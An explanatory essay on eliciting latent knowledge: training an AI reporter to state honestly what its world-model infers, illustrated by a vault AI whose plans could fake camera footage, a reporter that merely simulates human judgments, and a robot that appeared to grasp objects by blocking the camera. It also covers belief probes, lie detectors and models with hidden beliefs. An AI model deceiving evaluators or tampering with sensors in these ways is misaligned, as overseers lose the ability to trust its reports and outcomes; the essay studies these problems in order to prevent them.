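# Honest translation between an AI's world-model and human language

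## The problem: an AI that knows more than its outputs show

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report, in language people understand, what it has worked out about the world, even when nobody can check the report. The name comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation. *Latent knowledge* means what a model has worked out internally but does not reveal in its ordinary outputs. For example, a program that predicts what a camera will record outputs only images. Even if its prediction depends on a burglar waiting behind the door, the images won't show him until he walks into the frame.

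A fact can be hidden from one party and plain to another. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of Neptune, which astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus but nobody had identified by sight until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846. An AI may similarly have observations that the person asking it lacks. It may also have exactly the same data and interpret it better. In another of the paper's examples, a drone streams all its camera images and laser range measurements to a human operator. The drone's software uses the laser data to estimate the size and shape of nearby objects, but the operator can make no sense of it, so sharing the raw data does not close the gap.

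### World-models, ontologies and activations

A *world-model* is the internal representation that a person or an AI uses to infer what is happening and predict what comes next. A driver uses one when they see a ball roll into the street and brake because a child may follow it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that researchers use the term loosely. A world-model need not capture everything; a mathematical model of the atmosphere includes only what is relevant to the weather. Some world-models predict observations directly, such as the next frames of a video, while others predict how a compressed internal description of the scene will change.

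An AI can acquire a world-model without anyone setting out to build one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proved that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and gave an algorithm for approximating that model from the agent's choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extended the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, though randomness in an agent's choices makes the recovered model less accurate. The original algorithm estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and getting an answer in English would take further work.

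The distance depends on the model's *ontology*, the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. A family planning a picnic thinks about sunshine, showers and whether the grass will be dry, while a forecasting program represents the same weather as pressure, temperature and humidity at points on a grid. The program has no entry for "a nice afternoon", but a meteorologist could compute something close to it, because meteorologists chose the program's variables.

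A neural network's variables emerge in training; nobody chooses them in that way. Inside the network, an engineer finds *activations*, each of which is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one position in its input. A translation app computes different activations for the word "bank" in a sentence about a river than in a sentence about a loan, and this difference lets it pick the right foreign word. The numbers have no labels. In the easiest case that Christiano and colleagues consider, a single neuron (one number in the list) tracks whether a diamond is in the room, and people can look at that neuron. In the hard cases, a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internals.

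### The vault

The diamond comes from the story with which the ARC report sets out the problem. The owner of a diamond keeps it in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and of actuators, meaning the locks, motors and other parts that a computer can move. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate all this machinery well enough to stop a skilled thief, and so trains an AI to do it. The AI works in four steps:

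1. A learned model, the *predictor*, takes the camera's images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out.
2. People watch forecast videos and judge how good the outcomes look. A further model learns to predict their judgments.
3. A search runs through many action sequences and obtains a forecast and a predicted judgment for each.
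4. The vault carries out the sequence with the best predicted judgment.

The design is powerful because people judge only a plan's results and never have to follow its actions, which may be far too intricate for them. But they judge those results from a video. One plan might trap the thief, while another lets the thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake on the pedestal, or covers the camera's view with a picture of the room as it used to be. If the videos look alike, the plans get similar scores, and the search does not favor the one that protects the diamond.

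Roboticists now build machines this way. The humanoid robot in *WB-RSI* (2026) uses a learned world-model to predict future camera frames for each candidate action, scores them for progress on the task, and normally performs the best-scoring action. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a family of systems that work the same way. A second survey, *Agentic Robotics* (2026), warns that comparing more candidates creates more chances for a scoring error to lead to a wrong action. Giving a faked video a high score would be one such error.

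OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a project with DeepMind on which Christiano also worked, describes an early real case of an AI appearing to succeed on camera when it hadn't. People compared pairs of short video clips, and the AI learned to do what they preferred. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. The vault story is about tricks that, unlike this one, nobody notices.

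In the vault, the AI has information that the people lack. Suppose that in one plan, the thief takes the diamond while the camera works normally, and the camera then shows an empty pedestal. In another, the thief first feeds old footage to the camera, which goes on showing a diamond. To forecast both videos correctly, a predictor must compute something that differs between the two cases and tracks the tampering. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the predictor in some sense "knows" about the tampering. They do not formally define knowledge, but one sign they look for is a feature of the model's computation that reliably accompanies the fact and improves the model's predictions. The argument is good for facts that affect what the cameras show, but weaker for facts that make no difference to any forecast. It also does not imply that the network holds a tidy internal label for "camera tampered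 with".

Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to set up many independent sensors, including cameras that watch each other and a guard who walks in and looks, but they do not want to rely on them. A strong enough search may find plans that fool all the sensors at once. In the worst case, the AI incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report itself. Christiano and colleagues also consider it dangerous and unstable for the owner to be adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

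How much this matters depends on what one expects of future systems. Someone who thinks well-placed sensors will keep up with the AI's plans can reasonably rely on them. Researchers at ARC wanted methods that work in the worst case, because they feared that a method adequate for AI of roughly human ability might fail soon after AI passed that level, leaving little time to find another. They also considered not building systems that choose plans nobody can understand, but worried that somebody would deploy such systems anyway if they turned out to be very effective.

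A truthful answer to the question "Is the diamond still there?" would settle the matter more directly. The evaluators would ask it before approving a plan and reject any plan that gets a no. The answer is yes for the plan that traps the thief, and no for those involving the fake diamond and the covered camera. The evaluators do not need to know how the theft worked. Cotra pointed out in the comments on ARC's announcement of the report that the robber's technology may be beyond human comprehension, but a missing diamond is still easy to understand.

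### Bayes nets, the predictor and the reporter

To work on the problem with pen and paper, Christiano and colleagues needed a simple picture of how the AI and the human each think. They chose the *Bayes net*, a set of variables joined by arrows of dependence. Each variable comes with a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of its parents (the variables whose arrows point to it). Multiplying the right entries gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

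P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Inference means fixing the variables one has observed and computing the probabilities of the others.

A toy version of the vault needs four variables: the plan, whether the diamond is gone, whether someone has tampered with the camera, and what the image shows. Arrows run from the plan to the theft and to the tampering, and from both of these to the image. Suppose the image shows a diamond whenever the diamond is there or the camera is faked. For a given plan, let g be the probability that the diamond goes and t the probability of tampering, independent of each other. Then

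P(image shows a diamond) = (1 − g) + g·t

P(diamond gone, given that the image shows one) = g·t / [(1 − g) + g·t]

In another case, people cannot follow the plan. They see nothing unusual in it, so they assume g = 0.1 and t = 0.01. When the image shows a diamond, they put the probability of a theft at about 0.1%. But the plan lets a thief in and feeds the camera old footage. The predictor's tables reflect this, with g = 0.9 and t = 0.99, so inference in its net gives a probability of theft of about 90% from the same image.

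The first formula shows why a search that ranks plans by how likely they are to produce an image of a diamond would choose such a plan. The predictor puts that probability at 99.1% for this plan, compared with 95% for a plan that guards the diamond well and leaves the camera alone (g = 0.05, t = 0).

The real nets would be enormous, and the person's and the AI's need not share variables. A person might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's pack", while the AI has a separate variable for what occupies each point in space. Christiano and colleagues accept that no real network will reason as cleanly as a Bayes net. But they argue that an AI could plausibly think this way about some things some of the time, so a training method meant to work in every case has to work in this one. They also see no reason to think a messier AI would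 be easier to make honest. That seems right, but this means the Bayes net can only rule methods out, because a method that works on it could still fail on real networks.

In this picture, the predictor first infers what is going on by computing probabilities for its hidden variables, then turns the result into a forecast video. The *reporter* is a component trained to answer questions in human language using the predictor's internal state. In the report's first proposal, it is a second output of the same network and shares all the computation used for inference. Its training examples come from easy scenes, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious to the people who write the answers. The hope is that it will still answer correctly when the plans are too complicated for people to follow. It may do so if it has learned to translate what the predictor has inferred, but it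 may instead have learned to say what a person watching the video would conclude.

### Where the problem came from

An earlier form of the problem concerned an AI's goals. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagined an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then learns quantum physics, its new world-model may contain no atoms, so its goal no longer refers to anything. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis and proposed mapping each state of the new ontology to a probability distribution over states of the old one, so that the old goal could score the new states. The best map lets each model reproduce the other's predictions most closely. In de Blanc's test, an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor discovers that the corridor has five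 squares, not four. The computed map matched the ends to the ends and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares, so the agent still headed for the right-hand end. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies, and Christiano and colleagues later judged that it fails in much the same way as their own proposals.

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to specify an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given practically unlimited computing power and a crisp definition of diamond as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. *Ontology identification problem*, another article on Arbital, a website of alignment explanations, names two obstacles. The programmers may not know what carbon is ultimately made of, and they may not know how to find the diamonds inside the agent's world-model.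 The second obstacle leads to ELK. If the agent predicts the data from a webcam, those predictions are the only part of the model the programmers understand, and an agent whose goal is to see diamonds can achieve it by showing the webcam pictures of them.

In December 2021 ARC announced its report and described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The report credits the earlier work and narrows the task to getting right answers to plain questions, such as the one about the diamond, from models trained by today's methods. Earlier writers had wanted a translation good enough to carry a whole goal into unfamiliar situations.

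The authors expected to make significant progress by the end of 2022, towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change how the problem is understood. ARC's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (dated 25 November 2022 on GreaterWrong's index page *Eliciting latent knowledge*), returns to the example of a diamond watched by cameras and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. It describes a new approach to telling whether the diamond is really there or only appears to be. In June 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* still had to address ELK as an objection to any safety argument that rests on an AI's honesty. The same month, Friedl and colleagues proved that feedback on an AI's behaviour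 alone cannot guarantee an honest AI, even when all the feedback is correct.

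## What makes a translation honest

A reporter that answers every question correctly in easy scenes could work in two ways. A *direct translator* translates the predictor's conclusions about what is happening in the vault into human concepts. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer. Christiano and colleagues describe the first as reporting what the person should believe and the second as reporting what the person would believe.

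Reporting the diamond's location is fairly simple for the direct translator. It searches the predictor's points in space for the diamond, then checks which of the person's categories that point falls under. The human simulator runs a copy of the person's reasoning on the video and ignores those points, so any video that would fool the person leads it to the same wrong answer.

### The two reporters in symbols

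In Christiano's notation, the human world-model is W = (S, P, Ω, O):

- S is the set of possible histories, each an account of what happens over time, such as where the diamond is at every moment.
- P gives each history a probability before anyone has looked.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, here videos.
- O gives the video that each history would produce.

The AI has its own world-model, W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′). It has the same set of videos, Ω, as the human model, but the histories in S′ may look nothing like the person's. Questions in ordinary language get their meaning from the human model through a function called Answer, which takes a question q and a probability distribution over human histories and returns an answer.

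An idealised person who sees the video ω discards every history that would have produced a different video, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and answers from the result:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The direct translator needs one more ingredient, the *correspondence* c, which sends each AI history in S′ to a human history in S. It might gather a vast number of carbon atoms into the single object that a person calls the diamond. The AI first does its inference in its own model, and only then translates:

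IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

Applying c to a probability distribution means adding up the probabilities of all the AI histories that c maps to the same human history. This preserves the AI's confidence but loses some detail. For example, if the AI tracks individual bacteria and the person has never heard of bacteria, c keeps "Alice is sick" and drops the detail about bacteria.

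The human simulator also amounts to a map from AI histories to human ones, but an indirect one that passes through the video:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

c* computes the video that s′ would produce, and then what the person would believe on seeing it. Two AI histories with the same video therefore get the same translation under c*, even if they differ in other ways. The notation doesn't specify how long a description of c would be, or whether only one map qualifies as c.

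An example with invented numbers shows how much the two reporters' answers can differ. The video shows a diamond on its pedestal. The AI assigns a 90% probability to a theft with a faked camera and 10% to the diamond being there, and either would produce this video. Before seeing the video, the person thinks a theft is unlikely, and a theft with a faked camera very unlikely.

| What happened | Person, before the video | Person, after the video | AI, after the video |
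| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond present | 0.95 | 0.9989 | 0.10 |
| Stolen, and the video shows it | 0.049 | 0 | 0 |
| Stolen, camera faked | 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.90 |

The direct translator copies the AI's column and answers that the diamond is 90% likely to be gone. The human simulator computes 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.001) and answers that the diamond is 99.9% likely to be there. If the AI then learns something that makes it 90% confident the diamond is present, the direct translator's probability of theft falls to 10%. The human simulator's answer stays the same because the video hasn't changed. If the video had shown an empty pedestal, both reporters would have answered "stolen".

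The same difference appears in Conway's Game of Life, a world simple enough that Christiano and colleagues write out both reporters as code. The world is a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell with three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The predictor assigns probabilities to complete histories of cells. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each block of a thousand by a thousand. They explain these counts with a few types of object, including one called D, which has size 5 and moves diagonally.

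When someone asks whether there is a D at a certain place and time, the direct translator converts "D" into its pattern of cells and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain the pattern there. The human simulator converts each history into counts, works out what a person would infer from those counts, and averages the results. If another arrangement of cells gave the same counts as a D, only the human simulator would report a D.

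### Honest and truthful answers

The AI may be wrong, so reporting its conclusions is different from reporting the facts. Friedl and colleagues separate the two by using one model for how the environment really works and another for what the AI believes about it. Let Y be whatever the question is about. The answer y is *truthful* if Y = y in the real environment. It is *honest* if y is the AI's best guess, meaning that for every other possible value ŷ

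Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations)

where Pr is the AI's own probability. An AI is honest if all its answers are.

Their example of an honest mistake is a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. When they wrongly signal offside and he believes them, his call is honest but false, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee wrongly thinks the linesmen have taken bribes, so he disallows a goal that they correctly report as onside. He is also honest, since he says what he believes, but he had all the information he needed and made the mistake because his model of the world was bad.

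In the vault, the AI's honest answer is "stolen". If its probabilities are good, the diamond is still there about one time in ten, and the honest answer is false. The human simulator's answer, "present", is true in those cases but not honest, because the AI's best guess was theft. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers are the same when the AI is capable enough and its observations settle the question.

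They chose the best guess from several possible meanings of an honest answer. An AI could instead report its probability for each value, or the average value it expects. Suppose the vault held ten diamonds, and the AI thinks there is a 90% chance that all ten are gone and a 10% chance that all ten are still there. Its best guess for how many are left is zero, but the expected number is one, which the AI is sure is wrong. An AI that gives only best guesses will also answer "stolen" whether it is 51% or 99% sure. The probabilities seem most useful to an owner deciding whether to approve a plan.

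The definitions assume that the AI and the people asking share one set of variables. This leaves out *ontology mismatch*, the case in which the AI's world-model has no parts that line up simply with human concepts. Christiano's c can fill the gap. With it, the honest answer is the one with the highest total probability once c has carried the AI's beliefs into the human model. Without such a map, it is unclear what the definition would apply to, and Friedl and colleagues themselves ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in one's world-model. (They also rename the human simulator the "evaluation simulator", because the feedback in training need not come from a person.)

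### When a network knows something

Both formulas for the direct translator's answer, Christiano's and the one built on best guesses, start from what the AI believes. But in a real network, an engineer has to decide which activations, if any, amount to a belief.

In place of a formal definition of knowledge, Christiano and colleagues list seven signs that, taken together, strongly suggest that a model gave a bad answer while knowing a better one. In the vault, the bad answer is "the diamond is there" and the better one is "the diamond is gone". The signs then look like this:

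1. The question is plainly about something in the real world, the diamond.
2. The two answers are very different. A slightly inaccurate estimate of some quantity would not count.
3. The diamond's whereabouts have observable effects, and the owner roughly understands them.
4. The AI understands how people talk about diamonds and theft. It would answer correctly where the owner can tell what happened, if doing so improved its training score.
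5. The diamond's whereabouts matter to the AI's task, so that the best forecast depends on them.
6. Some feature of the AI's computation reliably accompanies the diamond's absence, and this connection makes its forecasts better.
7. On this particular occasion, the same feature gives the AI a much better forecast than it would have had if the diamond had stayed in place.

An AI could show the first five signs without knowing that the diamond is gone. The sixth sign rules out an AI that never detects thefts, and the seventh rules out one that usually detects them but missed this one. A perfect and permanent fake would make no difference to any forecast, so an AI would not show the seventh sign in that case. The list does not settle this case, because it does not claim that knowledge requires all seven signs.

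Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, take up a similar question for large language models (LLMs), which learn by predicting the next word of a text. An economist can find out what a person believes by offering bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. However, researchers can read and alter everything inside the model, which they can't do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to decide what to write. Their four standards for such a state are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

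*Accuracy* means that the state tracks the truth on questions where the model should know the answer. Researchers often check this with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read one property from activations. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to pick out true sentences, using training sentences without negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Penguins cannot fly", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Adding negations to the data is easy. The harder problem is that people must know the truth of the test sentences, and the true ones among such sentences are also widely believed. A probe that had learned to detect what people believe could therefore pass the test while making a form of the human simulator's mistake.

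*Coherence* means that the readings fit together. If the model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France. It should believe "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" equally strongly. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model that strongly believes the number is even should strongly disbelieve that it is odd. However, many properties other than the model's beliefs are also coherent.

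*Uniformity* means that the same way of reading the state works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Without it, success on questions that people can check gives little reason to trust the readings on questions they can't. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that truth seemed to correspond to different directions in activation space for positive and negated statements about cities.

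*Use* means that the model relies on the state to produce its output. Researchers test this by altering the state and seeing how the output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to buy a $50 or a $75 record player to save money. If pushing the activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsehood makes the model recommend the $75 one, that is evidence that it was using the state as a belief. The test is harder to interpret when nobody knows what the model is trying to do, since true beliefs help a deceiver as much as an honest speaker. All four standards come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein do not think any of them is enough alone.

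A network might also represent that the diamond is gone without believing it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers need to identify *propositional attitudes*, each of which combines a proposition ("the diamond is gone") with an attitude towards it, such as belief, desire or supposition. Finding the active concepts is not enough, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

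Chalmers would like a system that keeps a running log of an AI's attitudes. His sample log, for a chess player, records the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and the goal of making that move. The vault's owner would look for a judgment, with probability 0.9, that the diamond is gone. If the log listed the diamond's absence as a goal, that would mean the AI was trying to bring it about. Chalmers also allows that some of an AI's propositions may have no equivalent in human language. The log would then need new notation and might still capture them imperfectly.

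Most theories that Chalmers surveys hold that what a state represents depends on the information it carries, the use the system makes of it, or both. Researchers who trained a network to play Othello could read from its activations which tile was on which square, so the activations carried information about the board. When they changed the activation for a black tile on e4 to the one for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile, which showed that it used that information. Theories based on information work less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, those based on use often leave several interpretations open, and nobody has a complete theory. The sixth of the seven signs combines information and use, since it requires a feature that correlates with the fact and improves the forecasts.

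### The objection that networks have no beliefs

If networks have no beliefs, a direct translator has nothing to translate. Some critics argue that a language model doesn't know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's training objective does not determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans still came to track the truth about some things. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that language models may have no state that meets their standards for belief, and think that talking about the models' beliefs would then not be very useful. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more confident, arguing that language models satisfy key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation.

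Chalmers suggests avoiding the dispute by defining *generalized* propositional attitudes, which work like beliefs and goals in explaining behavior, and leaving open whether they are mental states. For example, we can say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70 without crediting it with a mind. These attitudes seem to be enough for the vault, where the owner wants to know about the diamond and doesn't need a theory of the AI's mind.

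Belief-like states must also explain what models do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on three kinds of problem: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher result. For each kind, they collected 500 cases and gave every model 16 prompts about each case. In three prompts they asked how likely something was, and in the others they asked for a decision, such as whether to take a bet. They then tried to explain all the answers with a single number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief.

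For highly capable models, a number inferred from some of the answers predicted the rest, ranking them correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. For the best models, just asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of using all the other answers. Weaker models were much less consistent, and often required a higher probability before acting when the prompt presented the same choice as a bet.

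This is good evidence that describing capable models as having beliefs is useful, at least on problems like these. It doesn't show how to find latent knowledge, because Smolin and Wilder infer the belief from the model's outputs. A human simulator that consistently answered and acted as if the diamond were 99.9% likely to be there would do very well on their test.

They also found that a belief may belong to a particular conversation. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities depended on the reasoning that came before. Chalmers similarly argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the thing with "quasi-beliefs" is tied to a conversation's memory and is not the abstract model. A reporter for such a system would have to specify whose beliefs it was reporting.

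Other researchers give a model a belief, then check whether it took hold. *Believe It or Not* (2025) judges implanted facts by how generally the model applies them, how well they survive challenges, and whether the model represents them internally as it does other beliefs. Training the model on synthetic documents did well on all three, while prompting and direct edits to the network had shallower or less reliable effects. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 test models with hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning and on new tasks. Lie detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning reached 82% balanced accuracy, partly because the verification favored beliefs that appear in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that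 current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

Christiano and colleagues think work on ELK can proceed without a theory of belief. They look for cases where a proposed training method fails, and for every method they considered, they found one where the AI clearly knew better than the answer it gave. If the only failures left are ones where it is debatable whether the AI "really knew", researchers will already have made significant progress. Until then, they have to rely on their own judgment of whether the AI knew, which Christiano and colleagues admit is unsatisfying.

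I'd-rather-not-define-it is a reasonable policy for rejecting methods on paper, where whoever invents the case also decides what the predictor computes.

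## Why correct training answers do not select the honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues use a game with two roles to rule out methods without running experiments. A builder proposes a way of training the reporter. A breaker then describes a possible predictor and a bad reporter that the training could produce from it. The breaker's case may be far-fetched but must be consistent, and the builder can ask for details to check that it is. If the case is consistent, the builder has to propose something else.

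The builder starts by training the reporter on people's answers about easy scenes, hoping that it will also be right about complicated ones. Training uses *gradient descent*, which adjusts the numbers that determine the reporter's answers in small steps that reduce the *loss*, a measure of how far those answers differ from people's. The hope is reasonable because translating what the predictor has already computed may be the most natural way to answer.

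The breaker replies with the human simulator. In every training scene, what a person would conclude is also what happened, so the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and have the same loss. It is not obvious which of them gradient descent would find. Bayes' theorem shows how little the training score reveals. Let T mean that training has produced a direct translator, H that it has produced a human simulator, and D that the reporter matches all the training answers. Then

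P(T | D) / P(H | D) = [P(T) / P(H)] × [P(D | T) / P(D | H)]

Both reporters are certain to match the answers, so the last fraction is 1. Someone who thought a translator four times as likely as a simulator before training should still think so after a perfect score on a million scenes. The first fraction on the right therefore determines the result, and it depends on the kind of reporter that this network and training procedure tend to produce.

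Christiano and colleagues don't let the breaker use silly reporters as counterexamples, such as one that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana". They expect ordinary precautions against overfitting to rule those out. The human simulator is harder to dismiss because it reproduces the process that generated the training answers, in which people watched videos and drew conclusions.

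### Mistakes in the training answers

If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator. Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for glass, and the person writes that the diamond is still there. The human simulator gets full marks for repeating this mistake, and the direct translator loses marks for answering correctly.

How many mistakes training can tolerate depends on how strongly it favours the translator in the first place. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, Christiano and colleagues reckon that it can survive any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. Collecting a billion examples without a mistake would take an error rate of about one in a billion. They think even that may be achievable, with several precautions:

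- Training can penalise an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better, so that arbitrary choices of wording don't count as errors.
- An AI critic can point out ways in which the person might be wrong. If the person then becomes unsure, the question drops out of the data.
- Developers can look for the few examples that do most to push the reporter towards simulating people, and then relabel them with great care or throw them out.

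Reducing the number of examples the reporter needs would also help, but some ways of doing this could backfire. For example, a reporter that shares parameters with the predictor might learn faster. However, if the predictor has to forecast people's behaviour, it already contains a model of them, which the reporter could use to simulate them.

Yudkowsky has put more weight on the problem of mistaken labels. He expected that for a powerful enough AI, the best way to predict a person's labels would always involve modelling the person. Christiano and colleagues set mistakes aside for most of their report, because both reporters would fit even perfect labels equally well. A method that favoured the translator given perfect labels would probably also tolerate a few bad ones.

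### Letting the trickster write the answers

The builder can distinguish the two reporters by using scenes that fool the person watching, provided someone else knows what really happened. In ARC's next proposal, a trusted human operator runs the vault, tries to trick the observers, and then writes the training answers.

Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses 9. An observer considers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right as long as the predictor has detected the tampering.

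The breaker's new reporter is a more diligent simulator. It still uses only human concepts, but it checks all hundred weaknesses and finds number 9. It can't do this perfectly for every trick, since an operator could, for instance, encrypt a message that would take an observer impossibly long to guess. But it only has to do as well as the direct translator, which is limited by what the predictor has worked out, so the two reporters are tied again. If the predictor forecast the faked video correctly, it had presumably identified the weakness, and the diligent simulator could do so too. If the predictor missed the weakness, both reporters get the answer wrong.

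After training, the vault's own AI may find a trick that isn't among the hundred. For example, some innocent-looking operations might corrupt the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no person knows about. The direct translator would report the tampering, but the diligent simulator would find nothing wrong.

### Teaching people what the AI knows

The builder can respond by improving people's understanding. People extend their world-models by reading, arguing and running experiments, all of which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science", and AI assistants could make it much faster. The assistants might be untrustworthy, so proposals such as debate and iterated amplification train AI only on tasks that people can keep breaking down until the smallest parts are easy to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these proposals work. The operator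 could then use the new knowledge to invent and correctly label tricks that would defeat any reporter relying on what people used to know.

The breaker objects that science may need more computation to reach the knowledge that the predictor got through gradient descent. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, the AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could easily take much more computation to train. They want a solution to ELK that needs only a little more computation than the unsafe system, because otherwise developers would be tempted to do without it. Within that limit, the assisted scientists may not learn everything the predictor knows. A reporter that reasons as well as possible from the scientists' understanding would then get a perfect training score but miss any tampering that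 depended on knowledge they lacked.

This is the least secure of ARC's counterexamples because it relies on a guess about relative efficiency. Christiano and colleagues accept that the builder could win the round by showing that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can, but they say it isn't yet clear how to show this.

### Imitative generalisation and ontology mismatch

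If gradient descent is such a cheap way to learn, people could use it to improve their own world-model. *Imitative generalisation* is a speculative scheme for doing so:

1. Define a space of possible changes to the human world-model.
2. Train an AI to predict what forecasts people, with AI help, would make if they adopted a given change.
3. Search for the change that gives the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find implausible.

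If z is a proposed change, and v₁, …, vₙ are the videos, the search looks for the z that maximises

log P(z) + log P(v₁ | z) + … + log P(vₙ | z)

where P(z) is how plausible people find the change, and P(vᵢ | z) is the probability that people who had adopted it would give to video i. The first term matters when several changes fit the data. Suppose that in a set of photographs, every poisonous mushroom happens to lie on a white plate. A network might learn to look for the plate. People would find "white plates make mushrooms poisonous" absurd, so the search would favour a rule about gills and caps that fits equally well.

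In the vault example, the builder hopes to find a change to the model that adds the missing facts about transistors and leaves "diamond" and "robber" as they were. The operator could then use the improved model to play tricks and label them. But the model that forecasts best may contain neither concept. It would predict the video very well, but the operator would have no obvious way to use it to answer questions about the diamond. Or the search might keep the old names and change what they stand for, which could be worse because the operator might not notice.

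This ontology mismatch can arise because training rewards the predictor for forecasting well, so it keeps familiar concepts only if they help it forecast. In the textbook version, the AI thinks about atoms while people think about solid objects. Christiano and colleagues use this version for simple examples, but they doubt it will happen and expect it would be comparatively easy to bridge. An AI could also use higher-level concepts than people do. For example, it might forecast society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants.

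*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK) describes messy mismatches as the most worrying case. In these, the AI's way of thinking is neither more detailed nor more abstract than ours and has no short explanation. The paper gives large language models as an example, because in 2021 researchers recognised some of their internal structure but not much of the rest. It adds that such models might mostly use human concepts that nobody had yet located. It leaves open whether finding the correspondence between the two world-models was 50% or only 5% of the remaining ELK problem.

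People could still study the new model directly. Christiano and colleagues imagine aliens handing us the code of a simulation that contains our universe. Civilisation might have taken tens of thousands of years to discover the rules, but with the code, people might match its parts to everyday things within a few years, and the right match might seem obvious once found. To turn this into a training method, the builder would have to say how people would recognise the right match for any model they might receive. Without that, the builder still has only a good predictor and a set of labelled examples that a human simulator can also fit.

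### The theorems of 2026

Each of ARC's counterexamples addresses a single proposal. Friedl and colleagues prove a more general result using *causal influence diagrams*. These are Bayes nets with two extra kinds of node, one for the AI's decisions and one for *utility*, the score that training is meant to increase. Arrows into a decision come from whatever the AI can observe when it decides, and arrows into the utility come from whatever the score can depend on.

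In the main example, an AI reads weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the diagram has arrows from sunshine to them, and the AI can use the measurements to guess whether the sun was out. But the developers have no record of sunshine, so they can't score answers about it against the truth, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the utility.

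A change in circumstances appears in the diagram as a new probability table for some of the nodes. For instance, the wind gauge might jam and always show zero. Friedl and colleagues call an AI *robustly capable* if it chooses the highest-scoring policy under every such change. If such an AI's score depended on the real wind, as measured at another station, it would stop relying on the jammed gauge and estimate the wind from the temperature and rainfall.

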